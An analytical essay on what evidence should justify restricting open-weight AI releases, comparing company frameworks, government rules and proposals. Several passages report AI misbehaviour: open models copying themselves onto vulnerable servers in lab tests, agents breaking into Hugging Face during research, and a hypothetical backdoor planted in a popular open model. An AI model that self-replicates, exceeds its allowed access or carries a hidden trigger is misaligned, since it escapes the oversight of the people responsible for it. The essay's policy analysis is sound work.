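If open models had a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm each year, the chance of three quiet years in a row would be 99.7 percent. If they were perfectly safe, it would be 100 percent, so three quiet years barely help us tell the two cases apart. Someone who first thought the cases equally likely should still give the dangerous one a probability of 49.9 percent. Only after about 3,000 quiet years would the chance of seeing that record in the dangerous case fall below 5 percent. Yet a risk that small can still justify expensive precautions.

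Three years without such harm are about as likely at a yearly risk of one in a million as at one in a thousand, so pessimists who prefer the higher figure need another reason for it.

Short records are much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If a harm had a 50 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of three years without it would be only 12.5 percent. Waiting for incidents is therefore a reasonable way to learn about fraud, if someone notices and reports it.

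Casper and colleagues compare AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 percent chance of nine straight successes. They say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings, which is unfair to some of the engineers. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and engineers at the manufacturer argued against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The damaged seals were much better evidence of the danger than the number of successful launches.

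We could also learn more about AI risk from near misses than from counting catastrophes. Suppose the 0.1 percent yearly risk comes from an average of one attempted attack a year, of which one in 1,000 succeeds. Over three years, we would expect three attempts on average, with only about a 5 percent chance of none. Investigators who recorded failed attempts could learn about the risk within a few years, rather than the millennia it would take by counting only catastrophes.

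Counting failed attempts at misuse could help predict later harms, but the failures are hard to detect when people run models privately. Analysts would also have to know roughly how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds. A better model might let more attempts succeed without changing the total number of attempts, and an estimate based on old records would then be too low.

### A baseline that moves with each release

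*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that a developer can compare a new model either with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. The second comparison can make every new model seem safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers do not consistently say which comparison they use.

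We can see the problem with invented numbers. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 percent, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level:

| Number of releases | Yearly risk | Increase from the latest release | Chance of a disaster within ten years at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | None | 9.6% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.10 percentage points | 10.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.24 percentage points | 23% |
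| 20 | 6.7% | 0.61 percentage points | 50% |

If each of 20 successive releases raises the risk by a tenth, the risk ends up almost seven times what it was at the start, even though every developer can truthfully report that its own model added only a tenth. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from open models can compound into a large one even if each seems acceptable.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. It suggests avoiding the problem by improving society's defences as models improve. If each release raised the yearly risk by a tenth and better defences then cut it by a tenth, the risk would be multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each time. After 20 releases, it would have fallen from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. But someone would have to keep comparing the risk with the original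 1 percent to know whether defences were keeping up.

AI companies already use each other's models as a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, referred to this kind of comparison, some only implicitly. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves, under certain conditions, to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with less protection. OpenAI, for example, said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the competitor.

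These clauses are understandable, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less if attackers can use another. However, Williams and colleagues point out that lowering those safeguards would still raise total risk if the harm grew with the number of users, or if people could do more damage by combining two models than by using either alone. A company may also misjudge a competitor's model, though this is easier to avoid with an open model, which the company can download and test. But a weakly protected open model stays available indefinitely, so a single release could give several closed developers a lasting reason to lower their standards.

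Williams and colleagues contrast this with European transport, where one principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This sets a minimum standard of safety. An AI developer that instead compares its model with the most dangerous one available could meet its own standard with a very unsafe model.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that treating marginal risk as an official standard justifies unacceptable risk-taking. An extreme example shows how this could happen. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2 percent:

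1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If one of the three developers stopped, the risk would still be 96 percent. Each could therefore correctly say that it adds only about three percentage points. Its contribution looks small because the other two are already so dangerous.

This is a reason to measure total risk alongside marginal risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. A developer could report how its model compares with current models and with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

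Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review from time to time whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold. But they also recommend lighter testing for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. That standard rises as closed models improve, so a model that needed thorough testing one year might need little the next.

### The costs of acting without evidence

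These problems alone don't justify restricting a particular model. Any release could conceivably cause a harm that no one has described yet, so caution requires a further reason, such as an unusually large jump in ability.

Restrictions also cause immediate harm. For example, a rule keeping GLM-5.2 off the internet would have slowed Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. Other harms from restrictions are as hard to see as the risks of a release, so a government that looks only at recorded incidents might overlook them.

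Often the best response to missing evidence is to look for it sooner. OpenAI trained a dangerous version of gpt-oss without waiting for someone to misuse the model. NTIA recommended that the US government measure how long open models take to match closed ones, support outside research and set thresholds for action. Such work can turn an argument about how a harm could happen into a controlled test before anyone is hurt, though it helps much less with harms that nobody can describe.

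### The argument over evidence-based policy

Lawmakers have had much the same disagreement about AI in general. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. He wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until people understood the marginal risks of AI.

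Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors defended a more careful version of this position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, meaning ones that are costly or difficult to reverse. They also called for incident reporting and monitoring so that governments could learn more.

Governments have good reasons to demand evidence before imposing strict rules. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. A government may also choose the wrong target. If the main obstacle for bioterrorists is getting materials, stricter checks on DNA orders could prevent more deaths than restricting models, and would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

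Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, they can train a language model not to insult a group of people and still miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with them. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company affiliations that it did not list. The article should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong.

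Some critics compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows how companies can abuse demands for evidence, but it fits existential risk poorly. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying strong evidence, whereas the evidence on AI takeover is much weaker.

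The ozone layer is a closer comparison. Chemists predicted in 1974 that certain industrial gases would damage it, and a British team reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The prediction gave people a reason to look for damage and to consider acting before they found it. But the chemists described a specific mechanism that others could test, and nobody can describe one for a harm that can't be specified.

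The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the publication of certain models. Process rules govern how they do it, and might require them to register a model, assess its risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

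The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Bommasani and his co-authors want strong evidence for highly committal policies, but most process rules are not highly committal. Casper and colleagues' argument supports requiring developers to test their models, but it doesn't by itself support a ban on open weights.

However, open models blur the distinction. A rule requiring a thorough risk assessment before release is a process rule, but it could delay the release by months. If no assessment could satisfy the regulator, the rule would work like a ban. Casper and colleagues also recommend reports on how people use a model and plans for shutting it down, but an open developer could provide these only for the copies it runs itself.

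They also somewhat understate the costs of process rules. They are right that registering a model is mostly paperwork and that the largest companies have already promised to assess their own risks. But an outside biological assessment needs specialists, and a university that wanted to publish a capable model might struggle to pay for one. They would apply some rules only above a set cost or amount of computing, which would spare most small developers. That threshold could still miss sudden gains in capability, since Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's scores on exploit-building tests by training an existing model further.

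### Waiting for a first incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues for letting governments act after a first disaster. His argument is also a reason not to worry too much about missing evidence. He cites 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as signs that governments will react. He thinks campaigners who demand a ban on open weights now would use up their influence and probably lose.

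Hacking fits this argument fairly well. Criminals hack people every day, so an increase would probably produce many visible victims before it threatened society as a whole. Alexander expects billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and perhaps a ban. Governments can move fast after a shock, as the US Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after 9/11.

But governments have been much slower to respond to non-consensual sexual imagery, the best-documented harm from open models. The United States adopted the TAKE IT DOWN Act 33 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and the European Union's ban on nudify apps took more than four years. Both laws cover images or apps, not the release of weights. A mass killing would surely provoke a faster response, but these cases give little reason to expect that governments will always panic, or that rules made in a panic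 over one harm will prevent another.

Alexander is also fairly relaxed about bioterrorism. He notes that the median number of deaths on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and that agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale well. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one would make governments act.

The median is the wrong figure for this purpose. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people, the median would be zero and the average 10,000. A contagious disease can also change from harmless to disastrous very suddenly. If each infected person infects 0.5 others on average, an outbreak that begins with one case will reach about two in total. At 0.9, it will reach about ten. Above 1, it can keep growing until people become immune or change their behaviour. A modest improvement could therefore turn a failed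 attack into an epidemic, with no stage in between as a warning.

Alexander admits that AI might improve too quickly for any such warning. RAND counted 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or about 0.72 a year. If attacks came at random at that rate, and the stage in which AI made them only slightly deadlier lasted one year, there would be a 49 percent chance of seeing none during that stage. Alexander replies that AI will probably also make attacks more frequent. If it tripled the rate, the chance of no warning would fall to 12 percent, but nobody has yet observed an increase.

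Even if an attack happened, investigators might not connect it with an open model. They would probably have to find the attacker's computer, since no company would have a record of the attacker's conversation with the model. Most of the public might see an anthrax attack with two victims as unrelated to AI.

Some gradual harms have no first incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that harm can build up through many separate uses and decisions without any single event that reveals the whole process. An open model with a slight political slant, built into thousands of products, might change what people believe without causing a scandal. Alexander's argument works best for gradual harms that come as separate, recognisable incidents.

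Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions, and that exception should also cover other concealed dangers. If someone planted a backdoor in a popular open model, it could spread to thousands of organisations before anyone triggered it, and the first visible incident might affect all of them at once.

Alexander could still be right about the politics, since an early campaign against open weights might well fail and make later ones harder. But he is arguing against using political influence to seek a ban, and says this shouldn't stop people from supporting policies that are good for other reasons. A government that expects to act only after a first incident can still require companies to report incidents, and can decide beforehand which ones would lead it to restrict new releases.

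## What evidence should a release policy demand, and what do current policies cover?

A government that doesn't want to wait for a first incident must decide what other evidence would justify stopping a release, and who has to produce it. Good evidence is often missing, so the burden of proof can often decide the outcome. The developer publishes the weights if critics have to show that the model is dangerous and can't, but keeps them private if it has to show that the model is safe and can't.

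### Two kinds of mistake

A release rule can let through a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model goes out, and G the benefit people lose if the rule blocks a harmless one. Blocking the release has the lower expected cost when:

pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G/(G + L)

If releasing a dangerous model would do as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the rule should block any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If it would do nine times as much damage, the rule should block any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. At 99 times as much damage, that threshold falls to 1 percent.

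Nobody can measure L for a harm that has never happened, so the formula won't settle many disputes. But it shows why voice-cloning scams and pandemics need different standards of proof. It makes sense to wait for near-certainty only when a mistaken ban would do far more damage than a mistaken release.

### Four proposed standards

NVIDIA and the 24 other organisations that signed its letter of 24 July 2026 put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn lawmakers against premature limits on open models. That standard would spare developers from rules based on guesswork, but read literally, it covers little beyond near-term misuse and past accidents.

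The likely error is to allow the release of a dangerous model, and the signatories concede that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't see. That is a reasonable case for equipping defenders, but it doesn't address a harm whose first demonstration would be a disaster.

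NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, proposes that the government collect the evidence itself. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would choose leading indicators, set a threshold for each, and list the measures they might take when an indicator reached it. For an engineered virus, the indicator might be how well closed models solve laboratory problems, and the threshold might be a trained virologist's score. Officials could respond by limiting the publication of weights or by tightening control of the materials an attacker would need.

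NTIA would restrict weights only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the government, which may act too late as a result. Officials have to measure a new ability, agree that it is dangerous and adopt a rule before open models have it too. The time they have is the capability lag, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway," and it is now only a few months. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them.

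NTIA's plan can cover any harm for which someone can name an indicator, with or without a malicious user. It can't set a threshold for a harm that nobody can describe, although a government with trained staff and legal powers would react faster to an unexpected harm.

Anthropic answered the letter on 27 July by proposing mandatory testing. Developers would have to submit every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for tests of hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Neither side would have to prove its case beforehand, because Anthropic wants the test results to show whether open models add risk.

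Anthropic also rejects banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which some officials were reportedly considering. Such a ban would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Anthropic thinks testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons. A testing rule that didn't include China would miss most of the capable open models.

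Anthropic doesn't say what result should stop a release, which is the hardest part of the question. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a danger but "cannot show that it is safe" to use a system. We can see why with invented numbers. Suppose one in ten models of some kind is dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is:

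(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

A 2.4 percent chance is low enough to allow the release if the threshold is 10 percent, but too high if it is 1 percent. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about the release. If the test doesn't measure the danger in question, passing it doesn't lower the chance from the original 10 percent.

Anthropic's standard suits foreseeable misuse and the kinds of loss of control that testers know how to measure. It would do little about fake sexual images, because many of the models that produce them would probably be exempt and the proposed tests cover other dangers. It would probably err by giving false reassurance when a dangerous model passes the tests, or by delaying releases needlessly if the tests flag too many harmless models.

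MIRI places the burden of proof on the developer. It told NTIA in 2024 that publishing weights is appropriate only if one can be confident it won't cause "significant harm". MIRI would accept a model as safe from misuse if skilled evaluators, using every feasible improvement to the model, couldn't get meaningful help with a dangerous task. It would also want to know whether the tests cover every way the model could do unacceptable harm.

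No developer can answer yes to that last question, so MIRI's standard covers all five categories, but only by blocking nearly every highly capable model, including harmless ones that would have done a lot of good. MIRI didn't apply it so strictly to 2024's models, which it thought too weak to cause a catastrophe. "Significant harm" is a much lower bar than catastrophe, and taken literally, the standard would have blocked Stable Diffusion, which couldn't threaten humanity but has harmed many women and children.

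A sensible policy would ask for different evidence for different steps. Weak evidence can justify requiring a test, and the results would supply much of what NTIA's plan needs. Withholding weights usually burdens people more than testing does, so it should require a specific reason, such as a test result showing a serious ability that open models don't yet have. For a harm that could kill millions, that reason can be good enough even if considerable doubt remains.

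Any such policy also has to define "sufficiently capable", and model size is a poor guide. NTIA points out that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, and that a personal computer can make a deepfake video. A rule based only on size or training cost would miss small models that are good at one dangerous task, so the policy also needs a trigger based on what a model can do.

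### What OpenAI and Meta require of themselves

Meta signed the industry letter, but its own *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, deals mainly with harms that nobody has demonstrated. The framework covers an outcome if four conditions are met. Meta must be able to trace and simulate a plausible path to the outcome. The outcome must be catastrophic. People must be unable to bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

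OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar conditions and adds that the company must be able to measure the dangerous ability. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

Meta may have signed the letter because it would rather have rules it can rewrite than rules a government enforces. But its framework is good evidence that a developer can plan for harms before they happen.

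Both companies compare the danger with a world without today's AI. In biology, for example, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, though it helps less if a company later relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's.

The conditions also exclude many harms, such as a fake nude of a schoolgirl or a hospital's leak of patient records, because these harms don't kill thousands of people. Both companies say they handle lesser harms through other safety processes. The requirement for a causal path excludes unspecifiable harm almost by definition, and Meta admits in a footnote that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

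For loss of control, Meta asks whether a model could deprive people of the means of control. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, because it thinks people can't foresee many of them. It currently tests whether a model could leave people unable to judge its safety before release or unable to monitor it in use. Testers can study both without knowing what would happen next. This approach works better for closed models, because Meta can't monitor a downloaded copy even if the model behaves perfectly.

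Both frameworks still treat self-replication as a research topic. OpenAI lists it among abilities that need better threat models, and Meta includes it among emerging risks that it can't yet assess rigorously. This now looks too lax, because open models have copied themselves between vulnerable servers in laboratory tests. Both companies could set a threshold for self-replication without knowing exactly how it would lead to a catastrophe.

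Meta applies its standards to open releases as well as closed ones. Before it publishes weights, it trains the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get from it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI's framework is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the framework's update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI did test altered versions of gpt-oss four months later, but a company can more easily skip a test that its own rules don't require.

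Meta has also softened its wording. In 2025, a high-risk rating meant "Do not release". It now means "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations lower the risk to moderate or below. The change is reasonable for closed models, where filters and account checks can reduce some of the risk. It should make little difference for open models if Meta applies the rule strictly, because so few mitigations still work after someone downloads the weights.

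How much a release criterion protects against misuse depends on how strict it is. One of Meta's example criteria requires a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80 percent of the requests on a test of dangerous biology, and to at least 40 percent when attackers use typical tricks. A model could meet this criterion and still give unsafe answers to up to 60 percent of the requests under attack. An attacker who fine-tuned an open version could probably reduce the refusal rate further.

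In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest danger level in the company's framework, for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

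OpenAI relies on three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. Only alignment comes with downloaded weights, so it is hard to see how an open model at this level could meet the same standard. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the framework, partly because agents had broken into Hugging Face during research, before any release. It promised a revision but was still judging Astra by the 2025 version in September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public deployment, including isolated test environments and close monitoring.

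### What governments require

Governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they address the most serious misuse, without prescribing technical measures. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, and that the EU AI Act imposes similar documentation and transparency duties. These requirements are much easier to meet than a requirement to prove that a model is safe.

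OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both laws. In California, it is the company's official account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In Europe, it is OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but the company still decides much of what it promises.

According to Tse and colleagues, the European code requires more than publication from developers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, test how well they withstand attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Some of these duties are harder for open developers than for closed ones, because open developers can report only the incidents they hear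 about, and cybersecurity can prevent theft of the weights before release but does nothing afterwards.

Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or its systemic risk can take on a provider's duties under the code. This could help when a company fine-tunes a model and sells it to hospitals, because the company can no longer leave all the testing to the original developer. It will help much less when an anonymous volunteer strips out the safeguards and uploads the result.

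Other laws, such as the European ban on nudify apps and the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, address existing harms but do not regulate the publication of weights.

American federal policy on releases is less settled. According to Anthropic, the Trump administration had moved towards mandatory testing by July 2026, while some officials reportedly considered restricting Chinese models. CAISI has the skills for such testing, but it assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading weights that were already public. Testing after release can warn users and defenders but can't stop a dangerous ability from becoming available. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

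### Two proposals for open-weight developers

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework specifically for open models near the frontier. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights, provided that uncensored and maliciously altered versions would also be acceptable. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release. The developer suspends the release of a red model and evaluates the model again.

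An open model leaves the green zone sooner than a closed one with the same ability, because more people can misuse it and the developer can't add controls later. Tse and colleagues also consider who could exploit the model. Ordinary users matter even if they can't fine-tune a model, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version anyone can run.

They count society's defences too, so a model might be acceptable only in a society that checks DNA orders. This makes sense for a service available in a single country, but people everywhere can download an open model, and a pandemic that began in the least prepared country would spread to others. Developers should therefore be cautious about relying on good defences at home.

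A model's zone depends on an overall judgement rather than a score. That flexibility is useful when evidence is thin, but it makes a developer's decision hard for others to check. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release without saying which zone it belonged in, although some of them work for its developer.

Another weakness of staged release is that the developer's controls all disappear when the weights go online. While a risky model is closed, the developer can check customers' identities, filter their requests and limit where they use it. Without these controls, the final stage is as dangerous as an immediate release would have been, unless the delay was useful, for example because defenders repaired their software or early users found a fault that made the developer change its plans.

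Zhang proposes a narrower reform that would have developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. Zhang compared the published policies of 12 developers and found these descriptions very uneven. The coding company Magic imagined a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "well-resourced" or "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA described no attacker at all for either weapons or hacking. Major open developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, though they have the least control over a model after its release.

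The choice of attacker can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hacking exercise each time it tries. An attacker who runs it five times has a 41 percent chance of at least one success. That chance rises to 65 percent with ten attempts and to more than 99.99 percent with 100.

Meta's first screening test for hacking allows ten attempts. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent of the simple exercises in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower, so the model in this example would pass. Someone with a downloaded copy could make many more attempts. Real exercises vary in difficulty, and a model may never solve the hardest ones, so extra attempts usually help less than in this example. Still, a developer should justify the number of attempts it allows, and could use Zhang's profiles to do so.

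Zhang's proposal covers only deliberate misuse involving weapons or hacking. It would make developers' tests easier to interpret, which is necessary for applying any of the four standards, but it can't replace a standard because it doesn't specify how much risk a developer should accept.

### Which harms the policies reach

In the table, a category counts as covered if a policy or proposal provides a way to identify and respond to its main harms. The table leaves out SB 53 and the European code because much of their effect depends on what each developer writes in its framework.

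| Policy or proposal | Near-term misuse | Foreseeable future misuse | Unspecifiable future harm | Non-misuse harm | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Partly: large-scale hacking | Covered: weapons and hacking | Absent | Partly: AI self-improvement | Partly: self-replication still under study |
| Meta's framework | Partly: large-scale hacking and fraud | Covered: weapons and hacking | Partly: tests for loss of control | Partly: loss of control only | Partly: self-replication still under study |
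| EU and US laws on sexual images | Partly: images and apps | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NTIA's recommendation | Covered | Covered | Partly: readiness to respond | Covered | Partly: needs a measurable indicator |
| Tse and colleagues | Partly: frontier models only | Covered | Partly: staged release and repeated tests | Partly: accidents | Partly: mainly through weapons |
| Zhang | Partly: hacking | Covered: weapons and hacking | Absent | Absent | Partly: weapons only |

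NTIA's recommendation is the broadest, but a government would have to carry it out, and monitoring risks is much harder than listing them. The company frameworks are strongest on foreseeable misuse, where closed models give some warning and testers know what to measure. Ordinary accidents are too small to meet the companies' definitions of catastrophe, and laws against sexual images don't cover them either.

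Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks, yet they adopt an earlier framework's red lines, which include it. A developer could reasonably conclude that it must stop at the loss-of-control red line but doesn't have to check whether its model is near it.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Tests and data filtering work best on dangers that developers can specify. A developer can leave sexual images out of an image model's training data, or virology out of a language model's, and then test whether fine-tuning restores the missing ability. In a newer approach, developers train a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model and withhold that part from the release. Anthropic considers this promising, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only in small models.

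For some specific dangers, the best safeguards are outside the model. NTIA suggests restricting physical materials, improving email filters and moderating content on websites. These measures also work against people who use a closed model or no model at all, without restricting access to the weights.

When developers can foresee misuse, they have time to stage access and warn defenders in advance. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers have the same abilities. An open developer can create a small window by giving security teams early access and sharing its test results with them.

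The length of that window should depend on how long repairs take, so advance notice is much more useful against hacking than against a new virus. If defenders can't prepare within any realistic delay, a staged release only postpones the danger, and the developer needs a stronger reason to publish the weights at all.

Some measures that would be almost useless against criminals can help reduce non-misuse harm. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights to catch dangerous requests and answers. Anyone can switch the filter off, but well-meaning users, such as hospitals, have no reason to. Clear documentation also helps, because such users want to know about a model's faults.

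Sites that host models could also pass on warnings when a developer finds a flaw. To do this well, they would need to know which original each altered version came from. Researchers are developing ways to infer this from a model's weights, though a determined person can defeat them. That weakness matters less here, because most companies that fine-tune a model have no reason to hide where it came from.

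When a model is far more capable than existing open ones and nobody can describe the harm it might do, a developer can start with kinds of access it can withdraw. It can host the model, let customers fine-tune it through a service, and give independent researchers deeper access. If these steps reveal nothing serious, it can then publish the weights, which can't be undone.

Governments can prepare for unexpected harms by building general resilience, meaning defences that work whatever caused the damage. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after a criminal attack, an accident with an AI agent or a fault in its own software. Stockpiles of protective equipment help against both natural and engineered diseases. These measures are easier to justify than restrictions based on an unknown harm, because they will probably be useful even if the harm never occurs.

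Resilience is a poor answer to existential risk, since nobody could recover afterwards. Early tests and a period of hosted access matter more, and the standard of proof should move closer to MIRI's as models gain abilities that could cause such a catastrophe. A developer whose model can find vulnerable machines and copy itself onto them without help should have to explain why publishing the weights would be safe, and it shouldn't be enough to say that no such model has yet caused a disaster.
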